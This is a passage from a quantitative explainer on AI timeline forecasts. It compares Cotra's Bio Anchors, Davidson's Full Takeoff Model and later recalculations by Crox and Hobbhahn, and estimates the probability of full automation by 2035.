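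That is also the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly software has improved as research on it grew. They then adjust r down for the need for experiments and up for AI becoming smarter as software improves. A better algorithm can make an AI researcher more capable as well as reduce the compute it needs. If an AI with better judgement wastes fewer experiments, r could exceed 1 even with a small α, but nobody has measured how large this effect is.

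#### What the 2025 simulation found

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant and assume that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Progress can continue until software reaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its starting point. As software approaches that ceiling, r falls steadily to zero.

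They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more compute in a recent year. They credit software with half of those gains, so fitting three years of progress into one would take six years' worth of software progress.

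The 60% depends more on the initial speed-up than on accelerating returns. At the median, software progress is eight times as fast from the first day, and a year at that constant speed would produce four years of overall progress. Acceleration adds little because r starts at 1.2 and declines to zero at the ceiling, falling below 1 a sixth of the way there. The acceleration is also weak while it lasts. If 900 times as much labour makes research eight times as fast, the exponent λα is about 0.3, and the second software doubling takes only 3 or 4% less time than the first.

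The size of the initial jump therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as r. Davidson and Houlden estimated it from surveys of AI researchers, a list of things that automated researchers could do, and a simple model. An r well above 1 and a distant ceiling matter more for their 20% scenario, which requires progress to keep accelerating. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its specific numbers.

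### Experiments as a bottleneck

Davidson and Houlden multiply powers of labour and compute together, so in their model enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In a CES function with ρ below zero, fixed computing power instead caps the speed of progress, however many AI researchers there are.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the case for such a ceiling. Economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If the same value holds for AI research, software can improve at most six times as fast as today. Giving labour and compute equal weight reproduces this figure, since with unlimited labour the labour term vanishes and leaves (½)^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

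That ceiling is below Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up of 8, and just below the six-fold speed needed to fit three years of overall progress into one. They give that outcome a 60% probability, but if the manufacturing estimate carried over exactly, it would narrowly fail to happen without more chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are similarly sceptical, and doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

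AI laboratories differ greatly from factories, however. Researchers choose which experiments to run and can test many ideas on small models first, whereas a machine operator can't easily redesign the factory to need fewer machines. With equal weights, the CES function also implies that a company with unlimited computing power but only its present researchers could improve its software at most 5.7 times as fast as it does now. Anyone who expects a larger speed-up has reason to doubt either the equal weights or the value of ρ.

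There is little direct evidence on how well labour can replace experimental compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 using changes in the relative price of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

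Companies use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. This does not show that experiments are irreplaceable, since a company with plenty of chips and few researchers would have good reason to run many experiments.

METR studied the problem on a small scale through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. Each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, which implies about 5,600 hours in total. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from the 78th record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. At METR's assumed wage, $10,000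 would pay for enough human work to increase speed by about 4%. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

The high failure rate suggests that better judgement could make many experiments unnecessary, but also that even good researchers need to run a lot of them. The 16 hours are an average, so they do not show whether later improvements took more hours than earlier ones. A contest on a small model also does not show how expensive it would be to test ideas for the largest models.

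Uneven progress can create a bottleneck even when experiments need little compute. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Training still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so it is slightly less than twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also begins to improve the other process. They expect the largest gains where a computer can check the result using little compute, such as in making a trained model run faster. New network designs take more compute to test.

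### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if human labour and compute stopped growing. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

(efficiency gained per unit of research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

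Progress keeps accelerating by itself if the product is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For a one-point gain to lead to another one-point gain, it would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from what companies report about their engineers, that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

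Suppose a new model scores one point higher. Research becomes 9% more productive, which eventually makes algorithms 9% more efficient, and that adds 0.585 points. The next round adds 0.34, and later rounds add less and less. If the loop's strength stayed the same, the gains would total about 2.4 points, including the original one. The loop would more than double the original improvement, but it is too weak to produce self-sustaining acceleration.

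The first quantity is close to Davidson's 1.25, although he assumed that both research and algorithms were growing much more slowly. Only the ratio of the two growth rates matters, so his errors largely cancel. The estimate is therefore somewhat more robust than either growth rate, but still too uncertain to show whether AI has passed the threshold. If algorithms improve ten-fold a year, as Epoch AI's reviewer thinks most likely, and nothing else changes, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% and the present 9% exceeds it. This may overstate the drop, because a higher estimate of algorithmic progress sometimes reflects a lower estimate of what extra compute contributes. In that case the 6.5 would also fall, which would offset much of the change.

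The threshold could instead be higher if research effort is growing faster than assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing nine-fold a year instead of three-fold, and algorithms are still improving only three-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 31%.

The 9% is the least certain number because it rests on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of roughly four times. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues see clear growth in these figures despite their flaws, and do not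 rule out that the feedback will soon become strong enough. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming argument that an acceleration would fizzle out.

Their calculation also holds compute fixed, but companies are adding more. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that this route can produce self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop is too weak on its own, though they expect it to work more slowly. Davidson's simulation already includes this route. A shortage of experiments would therefore lengthen his five-year takeoff, but would not return it to twelve years unless AI also did little to improve chip design and increase investment.

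## How the simulations yield a probability by 2035

Bio Anchors includes none of this feedback, so Cotra could find the probability for any year with a single comparison between her requirement distribution and the effective compute a developer could afford that year:

P(affordable by year t) = P(requirement ≤ software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, all in year t)

As a rough example for 2036, suppose a developer would pay $1 billion for a training run in 2025, which is the only number assumed here. At Cotra's prices for 2025, each dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run provides 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, this reaches about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2036. That is far above the median for the lifetime hypothesis and well below the medians for the medium-horizon, long-horizon, genome and evolution hypotheses.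 It falls near the middle of the short-horizon hypothesis, between Cotra's median of 10³¹ FLOP and Epoch AI's of about 10³². Counting all of the lifetime hypothesis's 5% weight and half of the short-horizon hypothesis's 15% gives 12.5%. The other distributions are wide enough to add a little more, and Bio Anchors gives about 17%.

Epoch AI explains that Cotra's limit on how far algorithms can improve depends on the hypothesis, so the full calculation repeats the comparison for each one.

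### Cotra's estimates in 2020 and 2022

The figure usually quoted from Bio Anchors, 15% by 2036, is close to the model's output but not identical to it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gives it as her rough bottom line from the modelling, with a median of about 2050, and says her overall beliefs in 2020 were similar. According to Epoch AI, she adjusted the model's curve because she thought it overstated the chance of very early arrival, since regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could get in the way, and understated the chance of arrival in later decades, when researchers might have found other routes. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra also warned readers in 2020 that the numbers were "very much in flux".

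Two years later her personal estimate for 2036 had more than doubled.

| | By 2030 | By 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors output, 2020 | 8% | 17% | 2052 |
| Cotra's stated estimate, 2020 | | 15% | about 2050 |
| Cotra's personal estimate, 2022 | 15% | 35% | about 2040 |

Cotra's revision roughly triples the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65. It is justified only if what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2036 as in one that doesn't.

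The first reason she lists is that she lowered the bar for calling a model transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon learn to automate the rest of science. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the field tenfold would get there in one.

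Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI research might need only short-horizon training. Developers have huge amounts of code to train on, and a program shows much of the reasoning behind it, more than a biology paper does for the experiment it reports. She had favoured longer horizons mainly because she expected a transformative model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had still seen little evidence that anyone could train this ability without a lot of compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need that ability. So she gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with a middle value of 32 seconds in her short-horizon hypothesis.

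Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. At the growth rate in her model, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, this correction alone makes every date almost two and a half years earlier. Davidson's research persuaded her that rising investment and help from AI would speed up progress. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted. Weaker considerations favored later dates. Companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected, and newer scaling laws implied that models needed more training data per parameter.

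Cotra presents the 2022 figures as personal expectations, so readers can't recompute the 35% from a list of inputs. Together with her figure of 60% by 2050, they imply that the probability rises by 3.3 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2036, 3.8 points a year from 2036 to 2040, and only one point a year in the 2040s. When readers pointed out the sudden drop, Cotra replied that spending can rise quickly only while it is still low, so the chance per year should be highest during the spending boom. This explains why the rate would fall, but not why the fall should start in 2040. She agreed that more reflection would shift the numbers.

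She also acknowledged pressures that could have biased her revision. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to change it too little. Most of the people around her already believed in early dates, which could have led her to change it too much.

### Ten thousand simulated histories

Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times with different inputs and counted how many runs had reached full automation by each date. He couldn't use Cotra's single comparison because, in his simulation, how much compute is affordable depends on how much is required. If AI learns research tasks with less training, it starts helping with research earlier and compute grows faster.

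He gave every input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. For each run, the program picks the interval above or below the best guess with equal probability, then draws a value from it log-uniformly, so each order of magnitude within the interval is equally likely. The program instead draws the training requirement from the Bio Anchors distribution or from the alternative with a median near 10³¹ FLOP.

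For example, the effective FLOP gap has a best guess of four orders of magnitude and a range of one to eight. Half the draws fall between one and four, and half between four and eight. A gap of one to two orders of magnitude then comes up in about 17% of draws, and a gap of seven to eight in 12.5%.

"Aggressive" values here are those that make *takeoff* faster, and they don't always bring AGI sooner. For example, a narrow gap counts as aggressive but delays AGI for a given training requirement.

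The inputs also vary together. Davidson set a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, so a run with fast-growing software budgets usually has fast-growing hardware budgets too. If the rates were independent, slow growth in one would often offset fast growth in another, and the dates would vary less. He set a medium correlation between low training requirements and fast investment growth, which widens the range of dates at both ends. He set another medium correlation between high training requirements and wide gaps. This narrows the range, because a wide gap brings useful AI forward in the runs where AGI is hardest to train.

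Davidson suspects that he set the correlations too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common. But every input must stay between its conservative and aggressive values, which would make extreme outcomes too rare. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

### Rejecting draws that contradict the present

Some combinations of inputs conflict with the evidence available in 2023. If AGI took 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap were eight orders of magnitude, a system trained with 10²⁰ FLOP could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. GPT-3 could not do that many, although its training used well over a thousand times as much compute.

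Davidson handles such cases by redrawing the inputs until they no longer imply that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, he doesn't redraw the training requirement, since Cotra had already cut the low end of that distribution for a similar reason. Redrawing the other inputs lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and, for a given training requirement, makes AGI arrive somewhat later.

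By 2026 AI has very probably passed the 5% limit for research, at least in software. Under the task formula in Davidson's model, automating 5% of research tasks would raise research output by 5% to 17%. The technical workers METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A real gain of 1.4 times would mean that AI had automated 11% to 29% of their tasks. People often overrate their own productivity, but for the true share to be below 5%, these workers would have to be overstating even the lowest gain more than twofold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) also finds AI more useful for AI research at a given level of capability than its author had expected. Partly for this reason, the author now expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

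It is harder to say whether AI has passed the 1% limit for the whole economy. The limit depends on what AI could do once the organisations that use it have had a year to adjust, and economic statistics record only what it does now.

This doesn't invalidate the published runs, because Davidson applied the limits to the AI of 2023. But a modeller who moved the start of the simulation to 2026 and kept the same filter would throw out the inputs that best match the present. The modeller would have to change the 5% maximum for research to a minimum, so that the program rejected inputs under which AI still could not do that much. With a high training requirement, mostly wide gaps would pass the new test, and wide gaps bring AGI forward. If the program also redrew the training requirement, low requirements would pass more often, bringing AGI even further forward.

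How a 2026 training run compares with Davidson's requirements depends on how quickly algorithms have improved. On his best-guess curve, training AI that can do 5% of the economy's tasks takes 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and research tasks take somewhat less. If algorithms have improved 3-fold a year since 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly a fiftieth of the requirement for 5% of tasks. If they have improved 10-fold a year, the same run is equivalent to 10³² FLOP, enough for 20% of tasks. So AI's present usefulness in research might mean that Davidson set the early requirements too high, or only that algorithms have improved faster than 3-fold a year.

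### From percentiles to 2035

Davidson reports the dates by which various percentages of the simulation runs have AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The dates are in decimal years, so 2029.6 is in the summer of 2029.

| Share of runs | Median requirement near 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement near 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
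| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

He gives no figure for 2035, so the estimates that follow are calculated from his percentiles. They assume that the probability rises linearly between them.

With the higher requirements, 2035 falls between the 20% and 50% dates, which are 10.6 years apart. The start of 2035 is 2.3 years into that stretch:

20% + 30% × 2.3 / 10.6 ≈ 26%

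With the lower requirements it comes 1.3 years into the 10.4 years between the 50% and 80% dates:

50% + 30% × 1.3 / 10.4 ≈ 54%

These figures run to the beginning of 2035. Counting the whole year raises them by about three points, to 29% and 57%. The straight line probably makes all these figures a point or two too low, because the dates become sparser in later years, so more of the arrivals in each stretch should come near its start.

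Some of the runs behind these percentages have AI that could automate everything by the end of 2026. Nothing of the kind exists in October 2026, and if that is still true at the end of the year, those runs should no longer count. The remaining probability is

P(by 2035, given no arrival by the end of 2026) = (P(by 2035) − P(by end of 2026)) / (1 − P(by end of 2026))

With the higher requirements, the end of 2026 lies a third of the way from the 1% date to the 10% date, so 4% of runs drop out. The probability by 2035 among the remaining runs is (26 − 4) / (100 − 4), or about 23%. With the lower requirements, exactly 10% drop out, and the probability is (54 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 49%.

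| Full automation possible | Higher requirements | Lower requirements |
|---|---|---|
| by the start of 2035 | 26% | 54% |
| by the end of 2035 | 29% | 57% |
| by the start of 2035, given none by the end of 2026 | 23% | 49% |
| by the end of 2035, given none by the end of 2026 | 26% | 52% |

The absence of AGI so far is only weak evidence about which set of requirements is better. Someone who initially considered the two sets equally likely should now favour the higher one by 96 to 90, or 52% to 48%. This adjustment ignores what AI can already do, which is much more informative than the fact that it can't yet do everything.

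Davidson's own opinion in 2023 was closer to the first column. In a post about his draft, he wrote that AGI was unlikely to be developed by 2030 and that probably no one would be able to train it by about 2035. His research had made him more confident of AGI by 2060, because AGI would arrive later than that only if the training requirement were high and AI that speeds up research or earns trillions of dollars also came late.

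### Why the dates are earlier than in Bio Anchors

The median date in the Full Takeoff Model is 2043. Davidson puts the Bio Anchors median at 2053, using the same distribution of requirements for AGI.

He attributes the difference to three features of his simulation. Help from AI before AGI, both in research and through a larger economy, shortens the timeline by about six years. Faster growth in spending on training runs shortens it by about two years, and letting weaker models think for longer, in place of some training, shortens it by about five. These add up to thirteen years, but the actual difference is smaller because the effects overlap and the simulation also includes factors that slow progress.

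Davidson also compares single scenarios, each with its own training requirement and gap:

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Gap in orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The Bio Anchors dates in this table are for transformative AI, an easier target than full automation, so the differences would be larger if both models had the same target. The differences are also larger when AGI is harder to train, because there are then many years in which AI can help. If AGI is easier to train, developers can reach it mostly by spending more, before AI has contributed much.

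For a forecast about 2035, the difference between the early parts of the two distributions matters more than the ten years between their medians. Bio Anchors reaches a 10% probability in 2031, and the Full Takeoff Model reaches it in mid-2029, only about a year and a half earlier. By 2036 the probabilities are about 17% and 29%, so feedback and higher spending add about twelve percentage points even though Davidson's milestone is harder to reach.

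### What the percentage leaves out

With 10,000 runs, random sampling of the inputs makes the 26% uncertain by only about half a percentage point. More runs would reduce that error, but not mistakes shared by every run.

Some of these mistakes could be in the inputs. If algorithms improve faster than the aggressive values allow, no run will include that rate of improvement. Other choices are the same in every run, including the seventh-root formula for the automation curve and the assumption that organisations can use a new system as soon as developers have trained it.

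The equations could also be wrong. Neither model includes the data and training environments that AI needs, or the possibility that a war or government ban halts research. In Davidson's model, AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows, but he gives about a 6% chance of a sudden jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could bring full automation before 2035 even if the simulation puts it much later, while a shortage of data could delay automation that the simulation places before 2035 until after that date.

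All the runs also treat compute as the main obstacle. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Bio Anchors but still finds it useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI will arrive. That is a sensible way to read the model, but it means the probability for one particular year is less reliable than the range of plausible dates.

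Davidson had earlier made a forecast based on historical examples of comparable efforts, leaving out training compute and what AI researchers have achieved. Open Philanthropy gives the forecast's central estimate as 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The Full Takeoff Model gives 29% for about the same date with the higher requirements, and the difference gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. The lower figure suits someone who knows how such projects usually go but nothing about AI, so it deserves less weight now that there is much more evidence about AI itself. Giving it a quarter of the weight and the simulation the rest would produce 24%, or 45% with the lower requirements in the simulation.

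## Why small changes in inputs move the probability so far

Davidson reduces takeoff to a familiar formula: time equals distance divided by speed. The same formula gives a rough arrival date:

years to arrival = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of today's largest run) / orders of magnitude gained per year

The largest training run of 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson's best guess for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of about 11.5 orders of magnitude. The table compares three rates of closing that gap: the default growth rate in his simulation, the faster rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to both him and Cotra, and the measured rate.

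| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Years from 2022 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 29 | 2051 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 21 | 2043 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 11 | 2033 |

The formula leaves out help from AI and assumes that growth never slows. Even so, its latest date is only a year after the Bio Anchors date for the same requirement.

The formula divides by the logarithm of the growth rate, and these logarithms can differ more than the quoted multiples suggest. Doubling the logarithm halves the wait. Errors in the estimated compute requirement also move the date further when growth is slower. An error of one order of magnitude moves it by two and a half years at the slowest of these rates and by just under one year at the fastest.

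### A toy calculation for 2035

A range of possible requirements turns the date into a probability. For a toy calculation, suppose that the logarithm of the requirement follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4. These are round numbers that roughly resemble the distributions in the two models, and nobody has proposed them as a forecast. Then

P(by year t) = Φ((24.5 + v(t − 2022) − 35) / 4)

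where v is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point.

If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases by 7.2 orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2035. The largest run then reaches 10^31.7 FLOP, about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a probability of 21%. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it increases by 13.4 orders of magnitude. That puts the largest run 0.7 standard deviations above the mean and raises the probability to 76%.

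| Probability by | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 2030 | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| 2035 | 9% | 21% | 76% |
| 2040 | 20% | 45% | 98% |
| 2050 | 56% | 90% | almost 100% |

The assumed growth rate affects the probability for 2035 more than for almost any other year. The last two columns are 6 points apart in 2027, 56 points apart in 2035, and 10 points apart in 2050, with the largest difference in 2037. In 2027 the two compute budgets have had little time to diverge, and both are still in the thin lower tail of the distribution. By 2050 both have passed most of it. In between, they are on opposite sides of the middle, where the curve is steepest. Each order of magnitude of compute adds about ten percentage points near the mean, but little more than one percentage point at two standard deviations from it.

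The 76% holds only if growth continues at full speed to 2035, which would exceed the physical limits on training runs. In the two earlier cases where growth slows after 2030, the toy probability is 46% if algorithmic progress slows along with physical compute and 60% if it doesn't. Both are more than twice the 21%.

By 2035, growth of 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold adds about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Davidson's two median requirements differ by five orders of magnitude, and the choice between them also has a large effect. At 3.6-fold growth, lowering the mean from 36 to 31 raises the toy model's probability from 14% to 57%.

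A wider distribution makes the probability less sensitive to the inputs and protects the forecast from large errors, mainly by keeping it closer to 50%. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 4, the two growth rates give 34% and 64%, and with a standard deviation of 2 they give 5% and 92%. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says her distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts for this kind of reason that her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

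### Davidson's ranking of the inputs

Davidson tested his inputs one at a time. He moved each from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the others fixed, and ranked them by how much they changed takeoff speed:

1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
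6. how strongly the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace training

The training requirement comes first partly because it limits the size of the gap. It also affects how fast developers can cross it. If AGI is easy to train, the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap quickly by raising that share.

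The same effect makes the probability sensitive to the size of the gap. In Davidson's calculation without AI assistance, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross, while a gap of two takes only two or three, because raising the share of chips covers half of the smaller gap.

The parallel penalty and the software returns are exponents, so their effects compound as research speeds up. Davidson sets software returns at 1.25, while Kokotajlo prefers 2.5, which he thinks fits the evidence better. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the need to run experiments didn't slow it down, each doubling of software efficiency would take 34% less time than the one before at Kokotajlo's value and 13% less at Davidson's.

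This ranking is for takeoff speed, and one for arrival dates would look different. For instance, a wide gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier. In Davidson's figures for arrival, lowering the median requirement to 10³¹ FLOP moves the median date by almost ten years, and assuming that algorithms improve as fast as most measurements suggested in 2023 brings AGI two to five years earlier.

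Rankings of this kind also depend on the range the modeller picks for each input. An input can rank low because the result hardly depends on it, or because its range is too narrow to include the true value.

### Crox's recalculation

In 2025 John Crox used newer evidence to update two inputs to Davidson's model, the growth rates and the training requirement. In the model's original online version, full automation arrived in 2040.

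He used Epoch AI's measurements for the growth rates, about 12-fold a year in total. He raised the growth in the share of chips used for training but didn't change world spending on chips, because the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much. He kept Davidson's returns of 1.25 for software and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year to match the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency, about 3-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

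He also lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a figure he inferred from how much AI research AI systems could automate in 2024.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and it blames the failure of the older forecasts mainly on algorithmic progress. But changing the growth rates alone brings the date forward only to late 2034. Changing the estimate of how much compute AGI needs has a larger effect. This supports a reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, which argues that this estimate is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

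The new growth rates have less effect here than in the simple formula, where they cut the wait from 29 years to 11. This is partly because growth in the simulation already speeds up later, as investors recognize AI's potential and AI helps with research. The simulation also limits the largest training run to 10% of the world's AI computation. Faster growth reaches that cap sooner and then loses much of its advantage.

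The combined result is close to what dividing distance by speed gives. Measured from 2022, the new growth rates alone cut the 18-year wait to about 71% of its length, and the new requirement alone cuts it to about 56%. Multiplying the two gives 40%, or about seven years, which ends in early 2029. Two revisions that each seem moderate can therefore remove more than half of the wait.

Some inputs have much less effect. Crox also tried raising post-wake-up growth in world chip spending from 19% to 40% a year. In his updated central scenario, this brings takeoff forward by only about four months, because full automation follows too soon after wake-up for the extra chips to matter much.

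### Inferring the requirement from what AI can already do

Crox estimated that late-2024 AI systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. He estimated that they were trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, relative to 2022 algorithms. For o1 and Claude, he had to guess model size from their usage prices.

He then took Davidson's view that going from 1% to 100% of tasks requires six orders of magnitude more compute, two to reach 20% and four more to reach 100%. Getting from 1% to 20% takes 4.3 doublings, and a system at 2.5% has completed 1.3 of them. If the doublings are evenly spaced, it has covered about 0.6 orders of magnitude and has 5.4 left. The requirement for 100% of tasks is then 10²⁷ × 10^5.4, or 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, close to the figure Crox uses.

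With this method, the date no longer depends on estimates of the brain's computation. An error in the 10²⁷ estimate of the 2024 systems' effective compute also cancels out, because if the true figure were ten times higher, the inferred requirement would be too. The remaining distance depends only on the present share of automation and the gap.

Crox acknowledges that the share of a researcher's work that AI could take over is a guess, though he has some evidence for it. METR found in 2024 that the best models did about as well on a set of research and engineering tasks as people who had four hours, although people improved more when both had longer. Crox also reasons that researchers would pay something like $500 a month for AI tools, roughly 1% of a salary of $500,000. Neither test scores nor subscriptions measure the share directly. But raising the starting share from 1% to 10% shortens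 the timeline by less than a year and a half at 12-fold yearly growth, because it reduces the growth still needed from six orders of magnitude to about 4.5.

The gap in compute between 1% and 100% automation is the weaker part of the inference. AI turned out to be useful for research at lower levels of compute than Davidson's curve implied, so Crox kept the gap at six orders of magnitude and lowered the requirement for full automation. He could equally have kept the requirement at 10³⁶ and widened the gap to about ten orders of magnitude, which would leave nine to go instead of 5.3. Nearly seven of the ten would then lie between 20% and 100% automation, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible for that part.

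With 12-fold annual growth and no help from AI, closing a gap of 5.3 orders of magnitude takes about five years from the end of 2024, and closing a gap of nine takes a little over eight. Both give dates before 2035. If algorithmic progress and growth in physical compute both slow after 2030, the date for the smaller gap barely changes, but the larger gap pushes full automation past 2035. More help from AI could make up some of that delay, since a larger gap gives partly automated research longer to contribute. Still, the same observation about the AI of 2024 is compatible with full automation before or after 2035.

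Another problem is that the 2.5% refers to AI research, while the requirement Crox replaced is for the whole economy, which Davidson assumes is harder to automate. Crox argues that fully automated research would multiply effective compute by a million or more within a year, enough to automate the rest of the economy. His date therefore depends on a rapid software takeoff at the end, although most of the path to it does not.

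#### Conservative and aggressive cases

Crox worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet because the online simulation was too awkward to adjust in detail. His scenarios don't count AI's help with research until about a year before full automation.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that systems of 2024 could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100%, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
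| Yearly growth in physical compute | stays at about 4-fold | slows to 2.5-fold | slows to 1.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | stays at 3-fold | slows to 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold throughout |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035–36 |

The slowdowns take effect gradually, by the early 2030s. In the central case, developers could reach AGI by about 2030 even without a final acceleration from AI research, which brings the date forward by only a year or two. The conservative case is an AI winter in which developers add only three orders of magnitude of physical compute between GPT-4 and 2035. Crox dates its outcome to 2035 in his summary and 2036 in his description, so it could fall on either side of the 2035 cutoff.

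Crox gives an average date of 2030, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. This date is the middle of a few constructed scenarios and has no probability attached. Each outer scenario moves every input in the same direction, so it should be less likely than any one of its assumptions. But the outer scenarios don't mark the limits of what is possible. Crox mentions that the true share of automation in 2024 could have been 0.25% or 15%, both outside his range.

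### Hobbhahn and nostalgebraist on Bio Anchors

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research similarly revised Bio Anchors about two years after Cotra's draft. He kept its structure and changed the inputs.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles in | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Price of computation halves in | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
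| Model size relative to the brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on genome and evolution hypotheses | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

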